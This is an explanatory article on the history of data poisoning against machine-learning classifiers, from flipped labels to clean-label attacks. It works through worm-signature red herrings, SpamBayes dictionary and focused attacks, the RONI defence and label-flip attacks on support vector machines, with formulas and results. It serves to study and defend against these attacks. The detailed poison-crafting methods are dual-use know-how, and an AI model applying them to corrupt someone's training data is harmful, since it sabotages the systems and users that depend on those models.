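# Data poisoning from flipped labels to clean-label attacks, and what changed when training data stopped being checked

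## What data poisoning is and how an attacker is described

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters examples in a machine-learning model's training data so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. Each added or altered example is called a poison. The attacker may never touch the model itself, because whoever trains it on the poisoned data in the ordinary way unknowingly does the damage.

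In the 1980s, theorists were already asking how much malicious data a learning algorithm could tolerate. The first known poisoning attack on a practical system was in 2006 against software that detects computer worms, according to the 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST, the US standards agency.

### Learning from labelled examples

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into "cat" and "dog" or network traffic into normal and hostile. In supervised learning, it learns to do this from examples that developers collect, each an input paired with a label that names its class. A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that its answers match the labels as closely as possible. A loss function measures the mismatch, and the algorithm searches for the parameters with the lowest total loss.

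Developers usually split their data into three sets. They use the training set to fit the model's parameters, and the validation set, which the model does not train on, to choose between versions and settings. They keep the test set aside until the end, to estimate how often the finished model will err on new inputs. This procedure assumes that future inputs will come from the same distribution as the training data, an assumption that Barreno, Nelson and colleagues call stationarity in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006). An attacker who can write some of the training examples deliberately breaks that assumption.

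Poisoning differs from evasion, in which the attacker leaves training alone and tampers with an input to the finished model. For example, black and white tape on a road sign can make a vision system misread it, but the system reads the sign correctly again once the tape is removed. Poisoning changes the model's parameters, and the effect lasts until somebody retrains the model on clean data. It can also change the model's answers on inputs that the attacker never touches. A backdoor attack has elements of both, because the attacker plants a pattern, the trigger, in the training data and later shows the same pattern to the finished model. NIST calls backdoor attacks the only ones in the literature that need control of both training and test data.

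### The attacker's problem in symbols

A poisoner cannot set the model's parameters directly. The poisoner picks data, and then the victim's training algorithm picks the parameters, so every guess at a good poison has to reckon with how the victim will respond to it. Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem, one optimisation nested inside another. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, write it like this:

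$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; L(\mathcal{V}, \mathcal{M}, \theta^\star)$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \theta^\star \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D} \cup \mathcal{D}_p^{\delta}, \mathcal{M}, \theta)$$

The lower line describes the victim's training. $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of clean training examples, $\mathcal{D}_p^{\delta}$ is the set of poisons, and $\cup$ means that the two sets are combined. $\mathcal{M}$ is the model and $\theta$ its parameters. $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss, "arg min" means the parameter values that minimize it, and $\theta^\star$ is the set of parameters that training produces.

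The upper line is the attacker's objective. $\delta$ is the changes the attacker makes to the poisons, and $\Delta$ is the set of allowed changes, such as those that change no pixel's value by more than a small amount. $\mathcal{V}$ is a clean validation set that the attacker uses in place of the inputs the model will receive later, and $L$ is the trained model's loss on it. The attacker looks for the allowed changes that make the model perform as badly as possible on ordinary inputs after the victim trains on the poisons without knowing about them.

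That is an indiscriminate attack, which aims to raise the error on inputs in general. For a targeted attack, which aims to make the model err on one or a few chosen inputs and behave normally otherwise, only the upper line changes. The attacker now *minimises* $L(\mathcal{V}, \mathcal{M}, \theta^\star) + L(\mathcal{V}_t, \mathcal{M}, \theta^\star)$, where $\mathcal{V}_t$ pairs the chosen inputs with the wrong answers the attacker wants. The first term keeps the model accurate on other inputs. If the inputs in $\mathcal{V}_t$ contain a trigger, the same expression describes a backdoor.

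Barreno and colleagues analyse a case that can be solved by hand. Their detector draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of its training points, treats everything inside as normal, and periodically retrains on the points it has accepted. The average minimises the squared distance to the data, so computing it solves the victim's half of the problem. Suppose there are 100 clean points and the attacker adds 25 at the edge of the sphere, all in the direction of an intrusion the attacker wants accepted. The centre moves by 25/125, or a fifth of a radius. It can never move a full radius in a single round, however many points the attacker adds. Over many rounds it can move any distance, but the number of poisoned points required grows exponentially. With $N$ clean points at the start, a shift of $D$ radii takes at least $N(e^{D} - 1)$ poisoned points, where $e$ is about 2.718. For 100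 clean points, that is 172 poisoned points for one radius and 639 for two.

Neural networks have no such shortcut. To score one candidate poison exactly, the attacker would have to retrain the network, and do so again after every adjustment to the poison. Much of the ingenuity in later attacks goes into approximating the lower line with little computation.

### Wrong labels and right ones

The formula does not specify what the attacker does about labels. A poison has the form $(x + \delta,\, y')$, where $x$ is the original input and $y'$ is the poison's label in the training set, which may or may not be the true label $y$. For example, if $x$ is a photograph of a dog in a training set of cats and dogs, $y'$ could be "dog" or "cat".

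In a label flip, the attacker leaves the dog photograph unchanged but labels it "cat" ($\delta = 0$, $y' \neq y$). A dirty-label attack is any attack whose poisons carry wrong labels. This includes label flips, but also attacks that change the image, such as painting a yellow square in the corner of the dog photograph and labeling it "cat". In a clean-label attack, the attacker changes the pixels too slightly to notice and leaves the label as "dog", so a person checking the dataset sees nothing wrong.

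*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) covers label flips and clean-label poisoning with one threat model, which sets separate limits on how far the inputs and the labels may change. The model reduces to label flipping when the input limit is zero and to clean-label poisoning when the label limit is zero.

In the strict sense, a poisoned image is "clean-label" if an honest labeller, shown the finished image, would give it the label it carries. Published definitions are slightly looser. *SAGE* (2026) describes clean-label attacks as ones that perturb the input and leave the original label intact, while NIST describes them as ones in which the attacker doesn't control the labels. Both definitions would include an attacker who altered the dog photograph so heavily that it showed a cat and left the original label in place, even though the picture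 would then be mislabelled.

### The taxonomy of 2006

Barreno and colleagues also supplied the vocabulary that most later work uses. They sort attacks on learning systems along three axes, using the running example of an intrusion detector, which watches network traffic for break-ins.

Influence describes whether the attacker can affect the training process. In a causative attack, the attacker sends traffic that will end up in the detector's training data. In an exploratory attack, the attacker probes the trained detector to find an intrusion it misses.

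The next axis is the kind of security violation. An integrity attack makes the system accept something hostile as normal, such as a known exploit that a detector no longer flags. An availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes useless, for example when a detector blocks so much legitimate web traffic that the administrator switches it off.

Finally, attackers range in specificity from targeted attackers, who want one particular exploit to succeed, to indiscriminate attackers, who will accept any exploit.

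All data poisoning is causative. The other two axes were independent in 2006, so an attacker who wanted any exploit at all to get through was mounting an indiscriminate integrity attack. Later writers have tended to merge the two axes. Cinà and colleagues pair "indiscriminate" with availability and "targeted" with integrity, which is how the two words are mostly used now. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) still uses the older terms, modeling a "causative targeted attack" in which the attacker can change only labels.

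None of the three axes concerns labels, but Barreno, Nelson and colleagues considered who controls them when they extended the scheme in *The security of machine learning* (2010), which uses spam filters as its example. They assumed that the learner has some way to get the true labels of its training data, and remarked that careful hand labelling prevents the attacker from choosing the labels. A 2010 threat model therefore already included the restriction that later defined clean-label attacks.

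### Five questions about any attack

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what the defender checks. The taxonomy mostly covers what the attacker wants, and five questions cover the rest.

1. Who supplies the examples? It may be the developer's own staff, paid contractors, customers, or anybody with a website.
2. Who assigns the labels? Often it is someone other than the supplier. NIST gives the case of malware detection, where attackers can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform but antivirus software decides which ones count as malicious.
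3. Who checks them? Curation means selecting, labelling and checking examples, by people or by software, and its thoroughness varies enormously. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, consider the datasets behind modern networks too large and too mixed for anyone to inspect every sample.
4. What does the attacker know? A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data and the model's design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what the model answers when queried, and gray-box attackers fall in between. An attacker without access to the victim's model can train a surrogate model to stand in for it, make poison against that, and hope that the poison transfers.
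5. How much poison may the attacker use? This is the poison budget.

The answers depend on one another. Keeping labels correct makes an attack harder, and NIST notes that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned data than backdoors with wrong labels. An attacker has reason to keep the labels correct only when someone else assigns them or when someone checks them.

### How much bad data a learner can survive

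The mathematical work on the last question is the oldest. *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, by Kearns and Li (conference version 1988, full version 1993), studies a model that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed in 1985. (NIST lists the work under evasion, but the errors in it are all in the examples given to the learner.) The learner asks for examples one at a time, and each time, with some fixed probability, an adversary may replace the example with any input and any label. The adversary knows the rule to be learned, the distribution of the data and the internal state of the learner, and has unlimited computing power. The learner may ask for as many examples as it likes and is judged only by its error on clean data.

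Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee an error below ε once the share of malicious examples reaches ε/(1+ε). This holds for every nontrivial class of rules. In a recent version of the proof, a class is nontrivial if it contains two rules that agree on some input and disagree on another. For an error of 5%, the limit is 0.05/1.05, about 4.8%, or one example in 21.

That version, from Diochnos (2026), *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, needs only two inputs. One turns up 95% of the time and the other 5%. Two candidate rules agree on the common input, but one labels the rare input positive and the other labels it negative. A learner that gets the rare input wrong has an error of 5%, which is too high. The adversary uses every opportunity to supply the rare input with the wrong label. On average, out of every 21 examples, one comes from the adversary, 19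 are honest examples of the common input, and one is an honest example of the rare input. The learner therefore sees the rare input equally often with each label. It would see the same mixture if the other rule were true, so no amount of further data will let it tell the two rules apart.

Random mistakes are far less harmful. If labels are flipped at random, a learner can in principle cope with any flip rate $\eta$ below one half, because a rule with true error $R$ disagrees with the noisy data at a rate of $\eta + R(1 - 2\eta)$. At 30% random flips, a perfect rule disagrees with 30% of the data and a rule with 10% error disagrees with 34%, so the better rule still looks better. Diochnos shows that the number of examples needed is no worse when an adversary decides whether to flip each label, provided the examples are still picked at random. The damage in the theorem comes from choosing where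 the bad examples fall, which a poisoner can do.

The bound describes a worst case, with a distribution chosen to suit the adversary, so 4.8% poison will not necessarily ruin a particular model. The bound also doesn't show that smaller shares are safe. A targeted attacker may care about only one input in a million, and if ε is one in a million, the limit is also about one in a million.

The construction also depends on wrong labels. If someone honest labels the adversary's examples before they reach the learner, the rare input always arrives with its true label, and the learner can learn that label from one example. Clean-label attacks therefore have to work some other way.

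Kearns and Li stated their limit as a rate, and security researchers kept measuring the attacker's control as a share of the training data. Barreno and colleagues restated the theorem in 2006 as a limit on the fraction of training points the adversary controls, and in 2010 they called that fraction an important limitation in any attack on training data. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) still defines the budget as the number of poisons divided by the size of the training set, and gives 1% as a typical value. In a dataset of a billion images, 1% is ten million poisons, and researchers have since asked whether a fixed number of examples would be a better measure.

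## Worm signatures and spam filters, 2006 to 2008

Developers need examples of worms and spam to train worm detectors and spam filters, and attackers write those examples. Some of the earliest poisoning attacks exploited this. A correctly labelled worm can still mislead the detector that trains on it, so the attacker did not have to get anything mislabelled.

A worm is a program that spreads over a network by exploiting a software flaw in each machine it reaches. Firewalls block known worms by their signatures, which are byte patterns that appear in a worm's traffic and rarely in anything else. Polymorphic worms scramble their code differently for each attack, so most of their bytes are useless as a signature, but a few must stay the same for the exploit to work. In 2005, Newsome, Karp and Song's *Polygraph* presented software that automatically generates signatures from those bytes.

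Polygraph builds signatures from two pools of network flows, one suspicious and one innocuous. A flow is the data that one machine sends another over a single connection, and a separate program, the flow classifier, sorts flows into the pools. Polygraph can build several kinds of signature. A conjunction signature lists the byte strings that occur in every suspicious flow and blocks any new flow that contains all of them. A Bayes signature scores each string by how much more often it occurs in suspicious flows than in innocuous ones, and blocks a new flow if the combined score of its strings passes a threshold.

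### Harmless traffic in the worm pool

*Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) showed how a worm could fill the pool of suspicious traffic with fakes. Each time the worm attacks a machine, it also sends that machine a harmless fake with the same request format and nearly the same mix of bytes, but without the bytes that make the exploit work. Most flow classifiers of the time could not tell the two apart. Some treated all traffic to a decoy machine as suspicious, and others treated all traffic from a machine that had been scanning for victims as suspicious, so both kinds put the fake in the pool with the worm.

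One fake flow breaks a simple conjunction signature, because the exploit bytes no longer occur in every suspicious flow. Polygraph guards against stray flows by grouping similar ones first, so each copy of the worm shares some random strings with its own fake. Polygraph then tends to pair each copy with its fake and produce signatures made of the random strings. To defeat Bayes signatures, the fakes also contain fragments of text common in ordinary web requests, such as "Firefox/0.10.1". An innocent request containing the whole string matches all the fragments and scores higher than the worm. In one test, the highest threshold that still caught every worm also blocked 11.7% of innocent requests.

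Polygraph's designers had reported that it could work with a pool that was 80% noise. Perdisci and colleagues, who wrote their own version of Polygraph for the tests, defeated it with less noise. With one fake per worm (50% noise), they defeated all the signature types at once in 44% of runs with one choice of text fragments and in 20% with another. With two fakes per worm, those rates rose to 62% and 85%, respectively.

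This is a dirty-label attack because the fakes are harmless but the pool labels them as worms. In the same year, Newsome, Karp and Song pointed out in *Paragraph* that a sound initial classifier prevents it. Their example is dynamic taint analysis, which monitors the vulnerable software as it handles a flow and detects whether the flow takes control of it. This slows a server too much for everyday filtering, but it is needed only to label the training examples. Perdisci and colleagues also called for a more accurate flow classifier, though they considered such monitoring largely ineffective against worms that attack the operating system.

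### The delusive adversary

An attacker can poison training data even when every label is correct. Newsome and colleagues called such an attacker a "delusive" adversary. Every flow in the suspicious pool is the worm, but the attacker wrote the worm and can pad it with anything. Researchers who later did something similar with images coined the term "clean-label", while *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) used "delusive" again for altered training data with correct labels.

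In the randomised red herring attack, the attacker picks $\alpha$ irrelevant byte strings, called spurious features, and includes each one in each copy of the worm with probability $p$. Suppose Polygraph has collected $s$ copies. A given spurious feature occurs in all of them with probability $p^s$, so on average $\alpha p^s$ spurious features end up in the conjunction signature. The signature catches the next copy only if that copy happens to contain every one of them. The expected miss rate is therefore

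$$F(s) = 1 - p^{\,\alpha p^{s}}$$

With $\alpha = 400$ spurious features, each appearing in a given copy of the worm with probability $p = 0.995$, about 380 are still in the signature after 10 copies. The next copy contains all 380 with probability 0.15, so the signature misses 85% of worms. After 100 copies, 242 features remain and the miss rate is 70%. After 500 copies, 33 features remain and the miss rate is 15%.

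The attacker has to decide in advance when the signature should be at its worst. The value of $p$ that causes the most misses at $s$ copies is $e^{-1/s}$, so 0.995 is the best choice for 200 copies. A lower value does more damage early on and then stops working, as the formula shows for 400 features:

| Copies collected | Missed, p = 0.9 | Missed, p = 0.995 | Missed, p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
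| 10 | over 99% | 85% | 33% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 70% | 30% |
| 500 | 0% | 15% | 22% |

Newsome and colleagues tried the attack with a real exploit for a web server called ATPhttpd. The exploit needs 800 bytes of filler to overflow a buffer, and they replaced the filler with 400 two-byte features without making the worm longer. Polygraph's miss rates on 1,000 new copies of the worm matched the formula.

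If the attacker can tell when a new signature comes out, a variant called the dropped red herring attack is more damaging. Every copy starts with all 400 features, and all 400 go into the signature. The worm then drops one feature, and no copy matches until Polygraph collects one of the new copies and updates the signature. Then the worm drops another. Polygraph misses every worm until it has collected 400 copies.

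Newsome and colleagues also estimated how far a worm could spread in the meantime. They modelled a million vulnerable machines and a learner that monitors 1,000 internet addresses. A worm that scans addresses at random reaches about a thousand vulnerable machines for every copy the learner collects. They assumed that the learner can identify an ordinary polymorphic worm after collecting five copies, by which time the worm has infected 4,990 machines, or 0.5%. With red herrings, the worm infected 30.5% in the randomised version ($p = 0.999$) and 33% in the dropped version. The model favours the defender because it assumes that every new signature reaches all machines instantly.

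The attack is less effective against a better learner, such as Hamsa, another signature generator from 2006. Hamsa stops adding strings to a signature once the signature causes few enough false alarms, so it leaves out most of the red herrings. With the same 400 features, $p = 0.995$ and 100 copies, Hamsa missed 5% of worms, compared with 70% for Polygraph.

Red herrings also fail against Polygraph's Bayes signatures, because extra strings only raise the worm's score. Newsome and colleagues devised the correlated outlier attack for these signatures. The attacker finds strings that tend to occur together in a small share of innocent flows, and puts only some of them in each copy of the worm. If ten strings each occur in 5% of innocent flows, and each copy of the worm contains three of the ten at random, each string is six times as common in worms (30%) as in innocent flows, so it multiplies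 a flow's score by six. The worm's three strings multiply its score by $6^3$, or 216, but an innocent flow with all ten has its score multiplied by $6^{10}$, about 60 million.

The worm's exploit bytes also raise its score, but they would make up the difference only if they appeared in fewer than one in 280,000 legitimate flows. In Perdisci and colleagues' web traffic, their test worm's exploit bytes appeared in about one in 14,000. The defender must either block those legitimate flows or let every worm through, and collecting more copies of the worm does not help.

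Newsome and colleagues recommended analysing which bytes cause the exploit instead of just looking for common patterns. Venkataraman, Blum and Song later supported this in *Limits of Learning-based Signature Generation with Adversaries* (2008) by proving that, under common assumptions, any pattern-extracting learner must make at least a certain number of mistakes against an adversary.

### Spam that is labelled as spam

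Spam filters have the same weakness. Spammers had long evaded filters by padding their messages with innocent words. But if the recipient marks such a message as spam and the filter retrains on it, the filter starts to count those words as signs of spam.

*A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers* (Stern, Mason and Shepherd, 2004) measured this effect in a laboratory test two years before the worm papers. The researchers took a benchmark collection of 2,893 emails and added 100 words, drawn from the thousand most common in English, to the body of every spam message. Before the attack, 85% of the messages that their filter classified as spam really were spam, and afterwards 67% were. With a version of the filter that ignored uninformative words, the figure fell from 94% to 84%. This was the earliest of these attacks, and it already used correct labels.

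Stern and colleagues did not consider the attack an immediate danger, because all the big spammers would have to take part, and any who held back would get more of their own mail delivered. Filters that had already trained on plenty of clean mail would also change very slowly. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) reviewed the published experiments and concluded that poisoning was real but "either impractical or defeatable". In Graham-Cumming's own attack, it took 341,700 extra one-word spam messages to get 101 of 3,417 ordinary spam messages delivered.

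In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, did far more damage with about a hundred messages. They attacked SpamBayes, an open-source filter with over 700,000 downloads, assuming an organisation regularly retrains it on everyone's incoming mail. The attacker can write any message body but has little control over the headers, and the filter always trains on the attack messages as spam. If the victim labels the training mail by hand, spam is the correct label, "because they genuinely are spam". Nelson and colleagues treat always having this label as a restriction on the attacker, who could do more with messages that the victim filed as legitimate.

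SpamBayes splits an email into tokens, which are mostly words, and gives each token $w$ a score:

$$P_S(w) = \frac{r_S(w)}{r_S(w) + r_H(w)}$$

Here $r_S(w)$ is the share of training spam that contains the token $w$, and $r_H(w)$ is the same share for legitimate messages, known as ham. A token that occurs only in ham scores 0, one that occurs only in spam scores 1, and one that is equally common in both scores 0.5. The filter moves the scores of rare tokens towards a preset value, because it has little evidence about them. It then combines the scores of up to 150 tokens in a message, choosing those furthest from 0.5, into an overall score between 0 and 1. By default, messages that score up to 0.15 count as ham, those above 0.9 as spam, and the rest as "unsure".

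A small example shows why so few messages are enough. Suppose the training set has 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, and a word occurs in 50 of the ham and 10 of the spam. Its score is 0.17, a mild sign of legitimate mail. If an attacker adds 101 spam messages that all contain the word, it occurs in 111 of 5,101 spam messages and its score rises to 0.69. The new messages are only 1% of the mail, but they outnumber the 60 messages that already contained the word.

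The dictionary attack does this to as many words as possible at once. Nelson and colleagues tested one version with the 98,568 words of an English dictionary and another with the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an internet discussion system. The Usenet list worked better because it includes slang and common misspellings. The researchers added 101 attack messages to a training set of 10,000 real emails, half of them spam. With the Usenet list, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate email as spam or unsure. They argue that most users would then gain nothing from the filter and might switch it off, which would let all the spam through.

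The focused attack is meant to block one particular message. Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who wants a customer to miss a rival's bid, and who sends the customer spam containing the names of the rival's company, products and staff. They added 300 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000 and tried to block 20 legitimate emails, one at a time. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in the target, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets. The new classification is usually "unsure", not "spam". In the 2010 experiments of Barreno and colleagues, who used smaller inboxes with 1% attack mail, guessing 30% of the words moved 65% of the targets to "unsure" and only 5% to "spam". Guessing 90% of the words moved 79% of the targets to "spam".

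Both attacks meet the strict definition of clean-label, although the dictionary messages are conspicuous. *Availability Attack Case Study* (2019) describes the attack messages as mail that an uninformed user would likely recognise and label as spam. The attacker only needs the messages to enter the training set, so they can look like spam.

The "1%" also depends on whether one counts messages or tokens. Nelson and colleagues point out that when the attack messages were 2% of the mail, the Usenet version contained 6.4 times as many tokens as the whole original dataset, and the dictionary version 7 times as many. The attacker had therefore supplied more than 85% of the training tokens. In *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) wondered how big the messages had to be and suggested limiting the number of tokens the filter learns from each one. Mason, one of the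 researchers behind the 2004 experiment, also remarked that spammers had not used such attacks in the four years since. Later campaigns against deployed filters relied on wrong labels, which came from false reports about which messages were spam.

### Testing each message before training on it

An attack message that can't be detected from its label might still be detected from its effect on the filter. Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which trains the filter twice on a small sample of mail, once with the candidate message and once without, and tests both versions on other messages with known labels. If the version trained with the candidate makes substantially more mistakes, RONI leaves the candidate out of the training set.

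In the first test, RONI averaged results over five samples, each with 20 messages for training and 50 for checking. Adding one dictionary attack message reduced the number of ham messages the filter classified correctly by an average of at least 6.8, while adding an ordinary spam message reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between these two values caught every attack message and rejected no ordinary spam.

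Barreno and colleagues ran a larger test with inboxes of about 1,000 messages. A Usenet dictionary attack making up 1% of the mail had left the filter classifying only 47% of ham correctly. RONI rejected every attack message and restored the figure to 95%. But when there was no attack, RONI still rejected 2.8% of ham and 3.1% of spam. The share of ham classified correctly fell from 97% to 95%, although the share of spam rose from 80% to 87%, perhaps because some ordinary messages confuse the filter more than they help. Training also took about a hundred times as long in their unoptimised version. RONI may also reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, which would slow down learning.

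RONI is much less effective against focused attacks, because their damage falls on a future email that is not among the messages RONI uses to measure harm. When the attacker knew every word of the target, RONI removed only 25% of the attack messages, and the filter still classified 79% of the targets as spam or unsure. Attackers can also deliberately keep the effect of each poison small. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) tested RONI and a variant that takes the target into account on poison for a malware detector. Both missed most of the poisons that had a low negative impact.

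The defence also needs some mail that the defender already trusts. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) notes that such data can be expensive or impossible to collect, and that a defender with plenty of it could train on it alone. If people choose the trusted examples by eye, correctly labelled poison they don't notice can get into the trusted set too.

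## Flipping labels to break support vector machines, 2011 to 2015

The attackers of the SpamBayes filter could write any message they liked, but its label was always "spam". Nelson, who had led the SpamBayes work, studied the reverse case with Biggio and Laskov in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011). Their attacker can change some of the labels in a training set but not the examples. The paper attacked the support vector machine, a very successful classifier at the time. Cinà and colleagues credit the paper as the origin of label-flip poisoning. Five years before it, Newsome and colleagues had described an attacker who needs no wrong labels.

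### How a support vector machine works

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes, labelled +1 and −1. It takes each input as a list of numbers $x$ and computes a score:

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

Here $w$ holds one weight for each number in the list, and $b$ is a constant. The SVM outputs +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative, so the boundary between the classes lies where the score is zero. For a point with true label $y$, the product $y f(x)$ is positive when the SVM classifies the point correctly, and it grows as the point moves further from the boundary on the correct side.

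Many different boundaries may separate the same data. The SVM looks for one with a wide strip on either side of it, called the margin, whose edges lie where the score is +1 and −1. The strip is $2/\lVert w \rVert$ wide, so small weights mean a wide margin. Real classes usually overlap, so some points end up inside the strip or on the wrong side of the boundary. The SVM charges for each of them with the hinge loss, $\max(0,\, 1 - y f(x))$. A point with $y f(x) = 3$ costs nothing, a point inside the margin with $y f(x) = 0.4$ costs 0.6, and a badly misclassified point with $y f(x) = -3$ costs 4. Training minimises

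$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\bigl(0,\, 1 - y_i f(x_i)\bigr)$$

The constant $C$ sets the penalty for a violation. A high $C$ narrows the margin to classify a few more training points correctly, while a low $C$ keeps the margin wide but allows more violations.

One can also write the finished SVM as a weighted vote of its training points:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, y_i\, k(x_i, x) + b, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_i \le C$$

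The function $k$, called the kernel, measures how similar two inputs are, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of training point $i$. A point beyond the margin on the correct side has zero weight, so deleting it would not move the boundary. A point on the edge of the margin has a weight between zero and $C$, and a point that violates the margin has the full weight $C$.

A linear kernel gives a straight boundary. With the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, similarity decreases with distance, so each training point mostly affects the area around it and the boundary can curve.

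### The search for the worst labels

Suppose the attacker may change at most $L$ of the $n$ labels. If $z_i$ are the labels after the attack and $f_z$ is the SVM that results from training on them, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{z \in \{-1,+1\}^n} \; \text{error}(f_z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_z = \text{SVM trained on } \{(x_i, z_i)\}, \quad \#\{i : z_i \neq y_i\} \le L$$

where the error counts mistakes on clean data. This is the bilevel problem of an indiscriminate attack, with the inputs held fixed.

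An attacker can use the hinge loss to estimate which labels are worth flipping. A point far out on the correct side, with $y f(x) = 3$, has zero loss and no influence on the boundary. If the attacker flips its label, $y f(x)$ becomes −3 and the loss jumps to 4, so the next training run will move the boundary to reduce it. For a point near the boundary, with $y f(x) = 0.1$, a flip raises the loss only from 0.9 to 1.1.

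Flipping the $L$ points furthest from the boundary is therefore a reasonable first guess, but each flip moves the boundary and so changes the effect of the next, and two flips may move it in opposite directions. To be sure of finding the worst set, the attacker would have to train an SVM on every possible combination. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 labels out of 100, and trying them all at a thousand SVMs per second would take about 550 years. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012) describe in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* an attempt to find the best 20 labels to flip out of 300, a choice with more than $7 \times 10^{30}$ combinations. They stopped the program after it had run for a month on a 12-core workstation.

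Finding the most damaging set of label flips is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the dataset. The attacks from these years are all heuristics that quickly find a damaging set of flips, with no guarantee that it is the worst one.

### Tilting the boundary

Biggio and colleagues' heuristic favors flipping the labels of confidently classified points and chooses flips that reinforce one another. Suppose the attacker may flip 10 of 100 labels.

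1. The attacker trains an SVM on the clean data. This gives each point a weight $\alpha_i$ and a confidence $s_i$, which is $y_i f(x_i)$ divided by the largest such value in the dataset.
2. The attacker draws a second boundary at random and computes the same kind of confidence, $q_i$, for each point under this random boundary.
3. Each point gets the value $v_i = \alpha_i / C - 0.1\, s_i - 0.1\, q_i$, and the attacker flips the ten points with the lowest values.
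4. The attacker trains an SVM on the new labels and measures its error.
5. The attacker goes back to step 2 with a new random boundary, repeats this many times, and keeps the ten flips that caused the highest error.

A point that violates the margin has $\alpha_i = C$, so its value is close to 1 and the attacker will almost never flip it. A point well beyond the margin has $\alpha_i = 0$. If it has $s_i = 0.9$ and $q_i = 0.7$, its value is −0.16. Another such point with the same $s_i$, but which the random boundary gets wrong with $q_i = -0.7$, has a value of −0.02, so the attacker flips the first point instead.

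The attacker uses the random boundary to coordinate the flips, flipping positive points on one side of it and negative points on the other, so that the false labels all push the SVM's own boundary to rotate in the same direction. Flips scattered around the dataset could partly cancel each other out. A later version of the attack, alfa-tilt, keeps the set of flips that rotates the boundary furthest instead of the set that causes the highest error.

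### Anticipating the victim's reaction

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert replaced the random draws with an optimisation called alfa, for "adversarial label flip attack". It searches for labels that the original SVM fits very badly but a newly trained SVM can fit well. Training on these labels moves the boundary far, and the new SVM fits the true labels badly.

In the original problem, the attacker maximises a loss while the victim minimises one. Alfa gives both the same objective, an SVM with a low loss on the false labels, so the attacker can search for the labels and the SVM together.

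The attack enters each training example twice, once with its true label and once with the opposite one. A number $q_i$ between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the $q_i$ above) determines how much the opposite label counts. The algorithm then alternates between two problems that standard software solves quickly:

- With the $q_i$ fixed, it finds the best new SVM. This is ordinary SVM training on weighted examples, and it is a quadratic programme, meaning that the objective contains squares and the constraints are linear.
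- With the new SVM fixed, it finds the best $q_i$. This is a linear programme, with no squares. For each point, it compares how much a flip would raise the loss under the original SVM with how much it would raise the loss under the new one, and it assigns the $L$ flips to the points with the largest difference.

In the first round there is no new SVM yet, so the algorithm chooses the points furthest from the boundary on the correct side. Later rounds revise that choice based on how the SVM changes. The $q_i$ values usually settle after five to ten rounds, and the attacker then flips the labels with the largest values. For 300 training examples, this took about three seconds.

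The two groups then worked together on *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015), which revised both attacks and added two more. One of them, alfa-cr, allows labels to take values between the two classes and adjusts them in small steps that increase the loss. This technique comes from a 2012 attack that moves the poisoned point itself.

The other new attack, correlated clusters, is closer to trial and error. It starts with a few candidate sets, each containing one random label flip. It tries adding random flips to each set, retraining the SVM after each one to count its mistakes, and extends a set with whichever flip did the most damage. It regularly discards the least damaging set, and if a set exceeds $L$ flips, it undoes one of them. Because it tests flips in combination, it can find groups of flips that do little harm separately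 but a lot together. The repeated retraining makes it much slower than alfa.

### How much damage the flips did

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues first tried the attacks on 200 artificial points in two classes separated by a parabola. An SVM with the RBF kernel had an error of 2.5% on clean test data. After the correlated clusters attack flipped 20 labels, or 10%, the error rose to 21.75%.

They then tested the attacks on five real datasets, using 500 training examples from each. With 20% of the labels flipped, the four crafted attacks raised the error to close to 50%. Three simple strategies, which flipped labels at random, nearest the boundary first, or furthest from it first, barely reached 30%. Correlated clusters did best overall, though alfa and alfa-tilt matched it on two datasets with far less computation.

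The benefit of the optimisation depends on the kernel. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert measured what share of the labels an attacker has to flip to raise the SVM's error to 50%, which is no better than guessing on their balanced test sets. These are their results for three of ten datasets, with 200 training examples each: census records (a9a), ground vibrations from passing vehicles (seismic) and satellite images (satimage).

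| Dataset and kernel | Random | Nearest first | Furthest first | alfa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a9a, linear | 43.7% | 72.2% | 27.1% | 29.8% |
| a9a, RBF | 31.5% | 74.9% | 18.8% | 12.0% |
| seismic, linear | 40.7% | 71.3% | 28.3% | 28.7% |
| seismic, RBF | 24.0% | 64.4% | 13.5% | 7.4% |
| satimage, linear | 45.4% | 70.3% | 29.8% | 25.5% |
| satimage, RBF | 41.8% | 68.8% | 28.7% | 22.3% |

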